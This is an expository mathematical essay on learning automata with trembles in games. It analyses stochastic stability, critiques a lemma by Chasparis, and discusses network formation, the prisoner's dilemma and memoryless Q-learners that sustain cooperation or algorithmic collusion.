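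From this point until the agents are nearly certain again, the equation without trembles applies, and the ratio of p(1 − p)² to q(1 − q)² stays constant along its solutions. A solution that starts near (B, A) ends at (B, B) only if this ratio is below 1, which requires agent 1's probability of A to be smaller than about the square of agent 2's probability of B. Here the square is 0.0025%, a thousand times too small. Agent 2's probability of B peaks at about 1.3% and then falls, while agent 1 plays A 99% of the time by t ≈ 6. Swapping the agents' labels makes no difference, since (A, B) leads to (A, A) in the same way. The (B, B) in the text is probably a slip, but the example still shows that the solution leaves the mismatch for a strict equilibrium.

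### Mixed equilibria need a separate argument

Theorem 7.1 still allows the agents to settle at the mixed equilibrium, where they get a payoff of only 8/3. Adjusting λ doesn't change this. Trembles dislodge agents from a mismatch by making them try an action that gives a higher payoff. At a mixed equilibrium, the agents already play both actions and get the same payoff from each, so trembling doesn't lead them to a better one.

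In the typewriter game, the payoffs make the mixed equilibrium unstable. If both agents lean slightly towards A, each has a reason to lean further. Proposition 8.2 expresses this instability as a condition on the agents' random moves. Near p = q = 1/3 the average motion vanishes, so the change in f depends on whether the two agents tend to move together. When they match, they earn 4 or 3 and both take a large step in the same direction, while a mismatch earns them 2 and moves them by smaller steps in opposite directions. Their moves are therefore positively correlated, and f rises by about 2.5ε² per step. By Proposition 8.3, the agents converge with probability one to the displaced pure equilibria if all the pure equilibria are strict.

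The published proof is weak here because its criterion requires the expected improvements to have an infinite sum over time. At the mixed equilibrium itself they are of order ε(k)², and the chosen step sizes make that sum finite. The conclusion still holds for the typewriter game, because the mixed equilibrium is an unstable rest point with noise in every direction, which is the case Pemantle's theorem covers. For constant trembles, Chasparis and Shamma had already stated that learners have zero probability of converging to a linearly unstable rest point.

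The condition is hard to use in larger games. Chasparis and colleagues suggested in 2011 that a similar calculation to the two-by-two one works for more actions and players. But by 2025, Chasparis called the check practically infeasible for more than two players, even when a potential function exists. This is one reason he abandoned the mean-field approach when he turned to fixed step sizes.

### Artificial barriers

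Research on learning automata, the engineering tradition from which this rule comes, uses what looks like a different remedy. It stops the strategy vector from ever becoming pure, instead of making the agent tremble. Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen (2021), in *Solving Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information Using Learning Automata*, set a lowest probability p_min and a highest probability p_max = 1 − p_min for two actions. After a win, the probability of the action just played moves a fraction θ of the way towards p_max, and the other moves the same fraction towards p_min. After a loss, neither changes.

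This is the same rule as constant trembles. For a trembling agent with two actions, the update can be written in terms of σ, the probabilities with which it actually plays, instead of x. When the agent plays an action and receives u, that action's σ moves a fraction εu of the way towards 1 − λ/2, and the other's moves the same fraction towards λ/2. The two rules coincide when p_min = λ/2 and θ = εu, with a loss treated as a payoff of zero. Apart from its shrinking steps and the cost of forming links, the 2008 rule of Chasparis and Shamma already contains these barriers, although Yazidi and colleagues describe theirs as the first of their kind.

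The formula for the loss from trembling therefore applies to barriers as well. It predicts that near a pure equilibrium an agent plays the worse action with probability p_min × U_j/(U_j − U_s), which is never below p_min. Yazidi and colleagues tested two games with a pure equilibrium. In the first, the first player wins 60% of the time at the equilibrium and 35% after switching, so it should play the worse action with probability 2.4p_min. In the second, the figures are 70% and 60%, and the predicted probability is 7p_min. In their simulations, the probability of playing the worse action stayed above p_min and was larger in the second game, as the formula predicts.

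Hassan, Yazidi and Oommen, in *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games*, extend the method to games that are not zero-sum, including some that, like the typewriter game, have two pure equilibria and a mixed one. They plot nine runs of a million steps each, and all nine ended near a pure equilibrium, usually the one closer to the starting point. When they set p_max so close to 1 that the tremble rate was positive but tiny, some runs locked in after all, which they attribute to rounding and the limits of the random number generator.

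A different option is to put the randomness into the update. *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in which the agent always plays according to x, but the update also pulls x towards a fixed mixed strategy c at a rate M. An agent at a pure profile therefore starts to put probability on other actions before it has tried any of them. Near a strict equilibrium, the probability of the unused action settles at about M·c_s/(U_j − U_s). Unlike the displacement under trembles, this value depends on the two payoffs only through their difference, so adding a constant to all payoffs does not change it. The rest points are still only approximate equilibria.

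## Network formation with a fixed step size: where many trembling agents spend their time

With shrinking steps, agents adapt more and more slowly. Suppose the payoffs change after 10,000 steps and leave two settled agents at a mismatch like the one in the typewriter game. With λ = 0.01, the better action takes about 1.2 units of time to reach a probability of 10% under the mean-field equation. That is about 120 steps at a fixed ε of 0.01, but about 23,000 with steps of 1/(k + 1). Chasparis keeps ε constant so that agents can adapt to such changes, and to changes in the number of agents.

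With a fixed ε, the agents lock in at some profile, as they would without trembles, and stay there until one of them trembles. Then they lock in again, either at the same profile or at a neighbouring one.

### One tremble at a time

Theorem 3.1 in the 2019 version of Chasparis's paper on positive-utility games shows that long-run time concentrates on pure strategy states. It also gives each state's share of that time and doesn't require a potential function.

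With n agents, at least one of them trembles on a share φ = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of all steps. On the other steps they follow the unperturbed dynamics. Two things happen as λ goes to zero:

- The average gap between trembles, 1/φ steps, grows without limit, while the time that agents need to lock in does not depend on λ. Agents who never tremble lock in with probability one, so they have almost always done so before the next tremble comes.
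- The share of trembles that coincide with another agent's tremble goes to zero.

In the limit, the agents therefore jump between pure strategy states, and each jump starts with a single tremble. These jumps form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. In each step of the chain, an agent picked at random chooses an action uniformly, and the unperturbed dynamics then run until everyone has locked in. Theorem 3.1 shows that the share of time spent near each pure strategy state converges to that state's long-run share in this chain. The share spent near mixed strategies, including mixed equilibria, converges to zero.

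When one agent trembles, all the others are at pure strategies and each keeps playing the same action, so only the agent that trembled can change its strategy. It chooses between its old action, with payoff u, and a new one, with payoff u′, and eventually settles on one of them. Each jump of the chain therefore changes the action of at most one agent.

### Why a second limit is necessary

For a fixed ε, Theorem 3.1 implies that every profile, including those that are not Nash equilibria, keeps a positive share of the time. This is because an agent can tremble to any of its actions and then happen to repeat it until it locks in, so the chain can get from any profile to any other. Chasparis (2025) states in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* that the limiting distribution covers the whole set of pure strategy states.

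In the typewriter game this share can be large. Even as λ goes to zero, the agents spend about 18% of their time at the two mismatches when ε = 0.2, and about 2% when ε = 0.1 (calculated below). The share goes to zero only if ε does too and the game satisfies some condition, because in a game without a pure equilibrium every pure strategy state is non-Nash.

For this limit too, λ has to go to zero before ε does. If ε went to zero first, with λ fixed, the agents would follow the mean-field equation and many trembles would overlap. In practice, φ therefore has to be small compared with ε, so that agents have time to settle between trembles.

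Chasparis wrote in the 2017 conference paper that the perturbation "excludes convergence to non-Nash action profiles", changed this to "may exclude" in the 2019 version of the longer paper, and returned to "excludes" in Part A of the aspiration study. The 2019 wording is safer for a fixed step size. The most precise wording is in the paper on weakly acyclic games, where Chasparis writes that the perturbation "eliminates non-Nash absorbing states". This is true for any λ above zero, but it leaves open how often the agents return to non-Nash profiles.

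### Adding up resistances

Which profiles survive the second limit depends on the probability of each jump when ε is small. Lemma 5.2 in the 2019 paper approximates the chance that a trembling agent locks into its new action by exp(η/(εu′)), where η is a negative constant and u′, the only payoff in the formula, is the payoff at the destination. Chasparis therefore defines the resistance of a move as 1/(εu′), so moves to high payoffs have low resistance.

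A standard formula for finite Markov chains then gives the long-run shares. A tree for profile s has one arrow out of every other profile, and following the arrows always leads to s. The share of s is proportional to a sum over all trees for s, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of the moves along its arrows. When ε is small, the trees with the lowest total resistance contribute almost all of this sum. By Theorem 5.1, as ε goes to zero, the only profiles that keep a share of the time are those with a tree whose total resistance is the lowest across all profiles.

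For the typewriter game, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, the cheapest trees are as follows. The common factor 1/ε is left out.

| Tree ends at | Cheapest moves and their resistances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | (A, B) → (A, A): 1/4; (B, A) → (A, A): 1/4; (B, B) → (A, B): 1/2 | 1.00 |
| (B, B) | (A, B) → (B, B): 1/3; (B, A) → (A, A): 1/4; (A, A) → (A, B): 1/2 | 1.08 |
| (A, B) | (B, A) → (A, A): 1/4; (A, A) → (A, B): 1/2; (B, B) → (A, B): 1/2 | 1.25 |

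The total for (B, A) is also 1.25, by symmetry. By this method, the agents eventually spend almost all their time at (A, A), and the two mismatches rank last.

Theorem 6.1 extends the exclusion to what Chasparis calls coordination games, with any number of agents and actions. In such a game, no other agent becomes worse off when one agent switches to a best reply. Games in which all agents receive the same payoff meet this condition. The formula printed in the definition compares only the moving agent's payoffs, which would make every game a coordination game, but the explanation and the proof use the stronger condition above.

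The proof starts from a non-Nash profile and lets agents switch to best replies one at a time. Each switch benefits the agent who makes it and hurts nobody, so the agents can't return to an earlier profile and must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. A set of arrows leading to the equilibria can therefore consist entirely of the best replies with the least resistance, while a set leading to a non-Nash profile must include at least one move with more resistance. Chasparis concludes that only pure Nash equilibria can be stochastically stable as λ and ε go to zero.

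### The retries that Lemma 5.2 leaves out

All of this depends on Lemma 5.2, and part (b) looks wrong. Part (b) equates the probability that the new action takes over with the probability of the shortest path, on which the agent plays the new action at every step until that action has locked in.

The argument is in Appendix C of the paper. To lock in, the agent has to play the new action at least as many times as on the shortest path, because every return to the old action sets it back. This step is correct, but the proof then multiplies the probabilities of playing the new action on that many single steps. That leaves out the agent's later chances to lock in after missing one of those steps.

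If agent 2 trembles to A at (A, B) with ε = 0.1, it receives 4 and then intends to play A with probability 0.4. The proof uses only the 40% chance that it plays A again on its next move. But if it keeps playing B, its probability of A falls gradually, to 0.32, then 0.256, and so on, so the chance that it plays A again at some point is about 90%.

The branching argument from the typewriter game does count these retries. While the new action is still rare, each play of it leads on average to u′/u further plays. For small ε, a single tremble then takes over with probability

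p = 1 − e^(−θ), where u′(1 − e^(−θ)) = uθ.

For a move from 2 to 4, θ is about 1.59 and p about 0.80. If u′ is lower than u, the only non-negative solution is θ = 0, so the probability goes to zero with ε. If the two payoffs are equal, x neither rises nor falls on average, and the new action takes over with probability exactly εu′, which also goes to zero. Chasparis's papers do not contain this estimate, and it contradicts the lemma for improving moves. For the move from 2 to 4 with ε = 0.01, the shortest path has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the probability of the move including retries is roughly 80%.

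We can also do the calculation for a fixed ε. Let h(x) be the chance that the agent ends up locked into the new action when it currently intends to play it with probability x. One step later, it has either played the new action or the old one, so

h(x) = x·h(x + εu′(1 − x)) + (1 − x)·h((1 − εu)x),

with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The tremble itself raises x from zero to εu′, so the chance of a takeover is h(εu′). Solving the equation numerically for the typewriter game, and putting the results into the chain of Theorem 3.1, gives:

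| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, payoff 2 to 4 | 94% | 84% | 80% |
| The same move by the shortest path alone | 76% | 14% | 0 |
| Takeover, payoff 2 to 3 | 78% | 64% | 58% |
| Takeover, payoff 3 to 2 | 22% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Takeover, payoff 4 to 2 | 16% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Long-run time at (A, A) | 51% | 77% | 100% |
| Long-run time at (B, B) | 31% | 21% | 0 |
| Long-run time at the two mismatches | 18% | 2% | 0 |

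The lemma is also inaccurate for worsening moves. Its estimate depends only on the destination, so it gives the agents the same chance of leaving (A, A) as of leaving (B, B), about 0.3% per tremble to the other action at ε = 0.1. The actual chances are 1.3% for (A, A) and 3.5% for (B, B). These errors don't change the ranking in the typewriter game, where (A, A) still comes first.

In other games it does change the ranking. Take this one:

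| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10, 10 | 2, 20 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 5, 10 | 3, 20 |

Agent 2 always does better with B, and if it plays B, agent 1 does better with B too. So (B, B) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. The agents end up there because a tremble by agent 1 from (A, B) to B takes over with a probability of about 58%, while the chance of any move out of (B, B) goes to zero with ε. But the lowest total resistances are 0.25 for (A, B), 0.30 for (A, A), 0.35 for (B, B) and 0.40 for (B, A), so Theorem 5.1 wrongly implies that the agents spend nearly all their time at (A, B), a non-Nash profile where agent 1 earns 2 and could earn 3. The error arises because the move that raises agent 1's payoff to 3 has a higher resistance than the move that lowers agent 2's payoff from 20 to 10.

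Agent 1 is worse off when agent 2 switches to B, so this isn't a coordination game and the example doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1. But it does show that Theorem 5.1, as stated, can't hold for every game with positive payoffs.

### Exclusion in weakly acyclic games

Once retries count, improving moves have no resistance in the limit. Exclusion then becomes easier to prove and holds for more games than Theorem 6.1 covers. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. All potential games and Chasparis's coordination games are weakly acyclic.

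Suppose a tree of arrows ends at a non-Nash profile s. Some improving path leads from s to an equilibrium. Adding the arrows of this path and removing the arrows that previously left its later profiles, including the equilibrium, gives a tree that ends at the equilibrium. The probabilities of the added arrows stay above zero as ε shrinks, while the probability of the arrow that left the equilibrium goes to zero, since no agent can improve on an equilibrium by moving alone. Every tree for s is therefore negligible compared with some tree for an equilibrium, so the share of time spent at s goes to zero.

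So uniform trembles exclude non-Nash profiles in every weakly acyclic game with positive payoffs, as long as λ goes to zero first and ε second. In the game above, this leaves only (B, B).

Chasparis handled weakly acyclic games differently, by changing the learning rule. Each agent also keeps an aspiration level, a slow running average of its payoffs. When a payoff is below this level, the agent reinforces the action less than usual, possibly by as little as a small constant h. Moves to a lower payoff then have a resistance proportional to 1/(εh), which exceeds all other resistances when h is small. The revised version of August 2026 still uses the shortest path for improving moves, but this is less of a problem there because the proof only requires worsening moves to be far rarer than improving ones. He also allows small bounded noise in the payoffs and requires that an agent whose move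 takes play from an equilibrium to a non-Nash profile lowers its own payoff.

### Six nodes build a wheel

In the network-formation game, each agent is a node that chooses which of its neighbours to link to. A link from node 1 to node 2 gives node 1 all of node 2's information, including what node 2 receives through its own links. A node's payoff is the number of other nodes whose information reaches it, minus κ for each link it maintains, where κ is between 0 and 1.

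A network is a Nash equilibrium if information from every node reaches every other and no link is redundant. With three nodes, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In a wheel, each node has one link and the links form a circle, so with κ = 1/2 every node earns 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. In a star, the centre links to both other nodes and each of them links to the centre. The outer nodes earn 1.5, but the centre has two links and so earns 2 − 2(1/2) = 1.

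Chasparis shows that this is a coordination game in his sense. An extra source of information is worth 1 and a link costs less, so a node that plays a best reply keeps access to everything within its reach, and other nodes that get their information through it lose nothing. One detail of the proof fails because the payoffs aren't all positive. A node may choose to have no links, and then it earns zero. This is fairly harmless because a payoff of zero leaves the strategy vector unchanged. A node that trembles to having no links learns nothing from it and goes straight back, while a node that starts without links gets no reinforcement for staying that way.

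He simulated six nodes arranged in a ring, each able to link only to the two nodes next to it, with κ = 1/2 and ε = λ = 0.005. Each node has four possible actions, so there are 4,096 action profiles. The nodes ended up in a wheel, where each earns 5 − 1/2 = 4.5, the most any node can earn in this game.

The branching estimate shows why a wheel would be more common than other equilibria. In one of those other equilibria, nodes 1 to 6 form a line, with each adjacent pair linked both ways. The four inner nodes pay for two links each and earn 4. Node 1 can replace its link to node 2 with a link to node 6 and still earn 4.5. Node 2 can then gain 0.5 by dropping its link to node 3, because it now gets the same information through node 1. Nodes 3, 4 and 5 can do the same in turn, which leaves a wheel.

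The first of these moves leaves the payoff unchanged, and at ε = 0.005 it takes over after about 2% of the trembles that start it. Each of the four improvements takes over after about 21%. Leaving the wheel is much harder, since any node that changes its links alone loses at least 0.5. If the shortest path were the only one, an improvement from 4 to 4.5 would have a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, and the nodes would in effect never leave the line.

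The simulation is a rather weak test of Theorem 6.1. It shows only one run, and λ isn't small compared with ε. With six nodes, one of them trembles about once every 34 steps, but a node in the wheel needs about 100 steps to reduce its probability of other actions to a tenth. New trembles therefore arrive well before the nodes have settled. These conditions are closer to those for the mean-field equation than to those of the theorem.

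In their 2008 network simulations, Chasparis and Shamma let three nodes choose their links with λ = 0.01, κ = 1/2 and a step size that shrank as 1/(k + 1). They plotted two runs of 100 steps, one ending in the wheel and the other in the star. The star is not a strict equilibrium here, because an outer node can link to the other outer node instead of the centre and earn the same. If setting up a new link carries an extra cost, the star becomes a strict equilibrium too and is stable under the mean-field equation.

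It is hard to tell from the second run whether the nodes would have stayed in the star, because with shrinking steps the whole run covers only about five units of mean-field time. The next five units would take about 15,000 steps. With ε fixed at 0.005, five units always take 1,000 steps.

### What trembling costs in a large group

The chance that somebody trembles rises quickly with the number of agents. With λ = 0.01:

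| Number of agents | Steps on which at least one trembles | Of these, steps on which two or more tremble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |

When there are 100 agents, they are almost never all at rest, so the picture of a single tremble followed by a long quiet period no longer applies.

How much a tremble lowers the total payoff depends on how far one agent's mistake spreads. In the six-node wheel, the nodes' payoffs total 27. If one node drops its link, the total falls to 12.5, because the circle becomes a chain and the information stops at one end. In a larger wheel, a single break also removes about half of the total. In half of all trembles, the node picks either no link or only a link to the wrong neighbour, which breaks the wheel. With 100 nodes and λ = 0.01, trembles alone would break the wheel on about 39% of steps, and the deliberate plays that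 follow some trembles would add to this.

A designer can lower λ to compensate. To bring the chance that at least one of 100 agents trembles in a given step down to 1%, λ has to be about 0.0001. Each agent then trembles once in 10,000 steps on average, and with four actions, it trembles to a particular one once in 40,000. If the agents are stuck at a profile that only one of them can improve, they may have to wait that long for it to try the right action.

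The long-run shares also become less informative about any run of realistic length. In the typewriter game with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the agents leave (B, B) about once in 29,000 steps and (A, A) about once in 80,000. A smaller ε makes these moves even rarer. Chasparis acknowledges this trade-off and notes that the longer running time may be prohibitive for engineering systems. He suggests starting with large steps and reducing them later, which would make the agents somewhat less able to adapt.

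### Exploring in phases

Each trembling agent learns while the others are learning too, a problem that Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel avoid with exploration phases. Their method uses Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action. It applies to stochastic games, where payoffs also depend on a state that changes with the agents' actions.

During a phase, every agent keeps its baseline policy fixed apart from some random exploration. Because the others follow the same policies throughout, each agent's estimates have time to become accurate. When the phase ends, all agents update their policies together. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) summarises the proven result that, in weakly acyclic games, the agents converge to an equilibrium as the length and number of phases go to infinity.

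Updating together can also trap agents in a cycle. At the mismatch (A, B) in the typewriter game, each agent finds that its other action would have been better. If both switch, they reach (B, A) and could keep swapping forever. The method therefore includes inertia, so an agent sometimes keeps its old policy even when it has found a better one. If each agent does so with probability 1/2, then after each phase exactly one switches with probability 1/2, which ends the mismatch. The chance that they still mismatch after five phases is about 3%.

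Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, added a rule for reaching the best outcome when the agents have a common interest. Each agent compares its latest result with its best result from recent phases, and tries new policies more often if the latest is worse. With suitable settings, the agents play a jointly optimal policy with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. In the typewriter game, that policy would be (A, A).

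Exploration phases require a common clock. Chasparis objects that this makes the learning less distributed, and that long phases make the agents slow to respond when the game changes. A later variant, *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), doesn't need a common clock. It combines inertia with learning rates that don't decrease. Like Chasparis's constant ε, these rates make agents gradually forget old experience, so their estimates can adjust after the other agents change their policies. The variant reaches equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic stochastic games.

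Exponential-weights learning, which Heliou and colleagues studied in potential games, needs no phases either. An agent divides each payoff by the probability with which it played the action, so the few trials of a rarely played action count for more. This removes the advantage that a frequently played action has under Chasparis's rule, where an agent can lock into an action just by repeating it. Uniform exploration is still necessary, because the estimates become extremely noisy when some probabilities are close to zero. If the exploration rate stays constant, exploration disrupts a large group just as trembles do.

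## The prisoner's dilemma: trembles end mutual cooperation

In the typewriter game, the profiles that trembles remove are worse for both agents than either equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, trembles remove the profile that both agents prefer to the equilibrium:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

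An agent earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict, but each agent earns 2 from it, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Chasparis wants agents to reach pure Nash equilibria partly because the efficient outcomes in coordination games are usually such equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium, so a method that excludes non-Nash profiles also excludes it.

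Whether the end of mutual cooperation is bad depends on who the agents are. If they are two firms and cooperating means charging a high price, their customers are better off when both defect.

### Cooperating for lack of trials

Without trembles, two agents can settle permanently on mutual cooperation. Starting from even odds with ε = 0.2, they have a 12.2% chance of both cooperating at the first step and every step afterwards, compared with 4.7% for mutual defection. With ε = 0.1, the chances are 1.8% and 0.26%. Cooperation is the more likely outcome because agents settle faster on profiles with higher payoffs, and mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

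The mean-field equation points the other way. If p is the probability with which an agent intends to cooperate, then

dp/dt = −p(1 − p),

because defection always pays 1 more. From even odds, p falls to 5% in about 2.9 units of time. Agents with very small steps follow this equation closely and nearly always end up defecting. So small steps, which protect agents from a bad lock-in in the typewriter game, protect them from a good one here. A pair that locks in on cooperation owes this to large steps and early luck, since neither agent has tried defection often enough to find out that it pays more.

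### What a single tremble does

Suppose the agents have locked in on cooperation and one of them trembles to defection. That agent earns 4, which reinforces defection more strongly than the cooperative payoff of 3 reinforces cooperation. Defection then takes over with probability about 0.45, according to the branching estimate. The two agents tremble to defection at a combined rate of λ per step, so at λ = 0.001 mutual cooperation lasts about 2,200 steps on average.

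The agents are then at one-sided defection, where one earns 4 and the other 1. The exploited agent doubles its payoff by defecting too, and its trembles to defection have a probability of about 0.80 of replacing cooperation. But only this agent can now gain from a tremble, so this stage lasts about 2,500 steps. The joint payoff falls from 6 to 5 and then to 4. At mutual defection, an agent that trembles to cooperation earns 1 instead of 2, and the probability that cooperation replaces defection goes to zero with ε.

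The resistance method also selects mutual defection. The lowest total resistances, without the common factor 1/ε, are 1.08 for mutual defection, 1.58 for each one-sided defection and 1.67 for mutual cooperation. However, the route behind the 1.08 includes an odd move, in which a defector who earns 4 goes back to cooperating for 3. This happens because resistance depends only on the payoff at the destination. The branching estimate is therefore better evidence for the result.

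The argument for weakly acyclic games covers the prisoner's dilemma, because agents can reach mutual defection from any other profile by switching actions one at a time, each raising its own payoff. Chasparis's theorem on coordination games doesn't apply, because an agent that switches to its best reply lowers the other's payoff.

For a fixed step size, a little cooperation survives. With ε = 0.2 and λ close to zero, the same calculation as for the typewriter game gives:

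| | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| A tremble to defection ends mutual cooperation | 86% |
| A tremble by the exploited agent leads to mutual defection | 84% |
| A tremble by the defector restores mutual cooperation | 50% |
| A tremble to cooperation ends mutual defection | 1.3% |
| Long-run time at mutual defection | 96% |
| Long-run time at one-sided defection | 3% |
| Long-run time at mutual cooperation | 1% |

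With these shares, each agent's average payoff is about 2.02. The agents do better in this game if they never tremble. The immediate lock-ins alone then guarantee an expected payoff of at least 2.14, since no profile gives the two agents less than 2 on average.

Near mutual defection, trembles also raise both agents' average payoffs instead of slightly lowering them. When an agent cooperates there, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. For small ε, each agent cooperates on a share of about λ of all steps, so both average about 2 + λ.

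All this assumes that λ is much smaller than ε. Cooperation also ends if λ is much larger, but then both agents drift towards defection together, and at λ = 0.01 they reach even odds of defecting after about 3.9 units of time. Two other assumptions matter more, namely that agents reinforce an action only by the current step's payoff and that they don't condition their choice on what happened in the last round.

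### Learners that can be disappointed

Under the rule described so far, even the lowest payoff reinforces the action that earned it. The Bush–Mosteller rule, an older model from psychology, gives each agent an aspiration level. A payoff above this level makes the agent more likely to repeat its action, and a payoff below it makes the agent less likely to do so. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) uses the Bush–Mosteller rule as an example of reinforcement learning because it differs most from the other rules studied there.

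Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied this rule to social dilemmas in 2002, and Segismundo Izquierdo, Luis Izquierdo and Nicholas Gotts later examined what trembling hands do to it. An outcome that satisfies both agents is self-reinforcing, so they can lock in there. Which of these outcomes withstand trembles depends on the aspiration level. With the payoffs above and a fixed level for both agents:

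- **Below 1**, every payoff satisfies. The rule then works like the one above with a constant subtracted from all payoffs, and trembles end cooperation in the same way.
- **Between 1 and 2**, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-reinforcing. One tremble can end cooperation, because it pays the defector 4 and disappoints the other agent. At mutual defection, an agent that trembles to cooperation is disappointed and goes straight back. Only two trembles on the same step can end mutual defection, so its share of the time goes to 100% as λ goes to zero, even with a fixed step size.
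- **Between 2 and 3**, only mutual cooperation is self-reinforcing. Trembles still disrupt it, but the agents have nowhere else to lock in. For a fixed step size, cooperation's share of the time therefore goes to 100% as λ goes to zero.

In the last case, the agents can take a very long time to return to mutual cooperation. In the usual version of the rule, the change is proportional to the gap between payoff and aspiration, divided by the largest possible gap. With an aspiration level of 2.5 and a step size of 0.5, one tremble moves both agents from certain cooperation to a 50% chance of cooperating. From there, the chance that they cooperate at every later step is only about 0.08%. Most attempts to return fail, so λ has to be small enough to leave the agents thousands of steps without a tremble.

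If the steps are small, the average motion dominates. For two agents with the same p, it is proportional to (1 − p)(1 − 2p − 4p²), which is positive below p ≈ 0.31 and negative between that point and full cooperation. Agents with small steps therefore hover around 31% cooperation and earn about 2.31 each.

This is a self-correcting equilibrium, where the expected change is zero but agents keep having both good and bad experiences. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) extends the idea to many players on a network and reports that the predicted level of cooperation is close to that found in experiments with people.

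### Q-learners that drift back to cooperation

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) suggests that learners who explore uniformly implicitly target Selten's trembling-hand equilibria. Its example is a game with three equilibria that all have a payoff of 1, two of which use a weakly dominated action. If the other agent plays the wrong action 1% of the time, the dominated action yields 0.99 instead of 1.00, and the learner moves away from it. By the same rule, learners in the prisoner's dilemma should both defect, but Q-learners can fail to do so.

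A memoryless Q-learner keeps one estimate for each action. It plays the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability λ it picks an action uniformly at random. It then moves the estimate for the action it played a fraction α of the way towards

payoff + γ × (its highest current estimate),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future payoffs. The estimate for the other action stays as it was.

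Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two such agents can keep returning to cooperation:

1. While both cooperate, the occasional trial of defection pays 4, so the estimate for defection slowly rises above the estimate for cooperation.
2. One agent starts to defect. The other now earns 1 from cooperating, its estimate for cooperation falls fast, and it soon defects as well.
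3. Both now earn 2 from defecting, and their estimates for defection drop quickly. They rarely try cooperation, so their estimates for it still largely reflect the time when the other agent cooperated too.
4. Cooperation looks better again, and both return to it at nearly the same time. Neither stays long enough with a defecting partner to learn how badly cooperation does there.

They call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoffs depend on both agents' actions. The coupling arises because each agent updates its estimates unevenly. With λ = 0.1, an agent updates the estimate for its preferred action on 95% of steps and the other estimate on only 5%. Perturbed learning automata store only the probabilities of their actions, so they have no payoff estimates that could become outdated in this way.

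The game in their paper has a parameter g between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2g, and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 + g and the cooperator gets g. With g = 4/3, multiplying these payoffs by 1.5 and subtracting 1 gives 3, 2, 4 and 1. Such a change doesn't affect how Q-learners behave if their starting estimates change to match.

For α close to zero and two agents with the same starting estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza show that cooperation can persist whenever

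λ < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 4/3, the threshold is about 0.29. At λ = 0.1, the formula implies that both agents prefer cooperation about 94% of the time, which gives each an average payoff of 2.89, though some starting estimates lead to mutual defection instead. Above the threshold, exploration is frequent enough that all starting estimates lead to mutual defection in this limit.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, agents started with estimates higher than any possible payoff in the game. They learned to defect only when g was low. At higher g, they went through irregular cycles and cooperated for much of the last 20,000 of 100,000 periods. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to agents with different exploration rates.

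The same mechanism can keep prices high. In one of Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, two firms with no costs choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 2. Each earns 0.625 if both choose the low price and 1 if both choose the high price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Firms that update only their estimate for the price they charged can settle on the high price, depending on their starting estimates. If each firm also works out what the other price would have earned and updates both estimates, they always end at the low price.

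### Why the order of limits matters again

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reach the opposite conclusion for the same kind of learner. They prove that, in a class of games that includes every prisoner's dilemma, the share of time spent away from the Nash equilibrium goes to zero as λ goes to zero with α fixed.

Their proof compares how many simultaneous explorations it takes to leave each resting state. In the game above with γ = 0, two settled defectors estimate defection at 2 and cooperation at 1. If one of them explores cooperation, it earns 1, as expected, and its estimates don't change. The other earns 4 from defecting, which raises its estimate of defection, so it keeps defecting. Leaving this state therefore takes at least two explorations on the same step. From every other resting state, a chain of single explorations, each followed by a period without exploration,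 leads to the Nash state. As λ shrinks, double explorations become far rarer than single ones, so the agents spend nearly all their time defecting.

The two results are compatible because Banchio and Mantegazza let α go to zero with λ fixed. But Xu and Zhao also tested how well this limit approximates learning with actual step sizes. With α = 0.05, a discount factor of 0.99 and λ = 0.00001, agents cooperated only when g was about 1.6 or more, although the approximation predicts cooperation over a much wider range. Reducing α to 0.005 should have improved the match, but it raised the g needed for cooperation to about 1.8.

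They attribute the gap to lost symmetry. In the approximation, two agents that start with equal estimates always keep them equal. In a simulation, one agent happens to explore before the other, and the differences between their estimates grow. Once both agents start defecting, they rarely stop.

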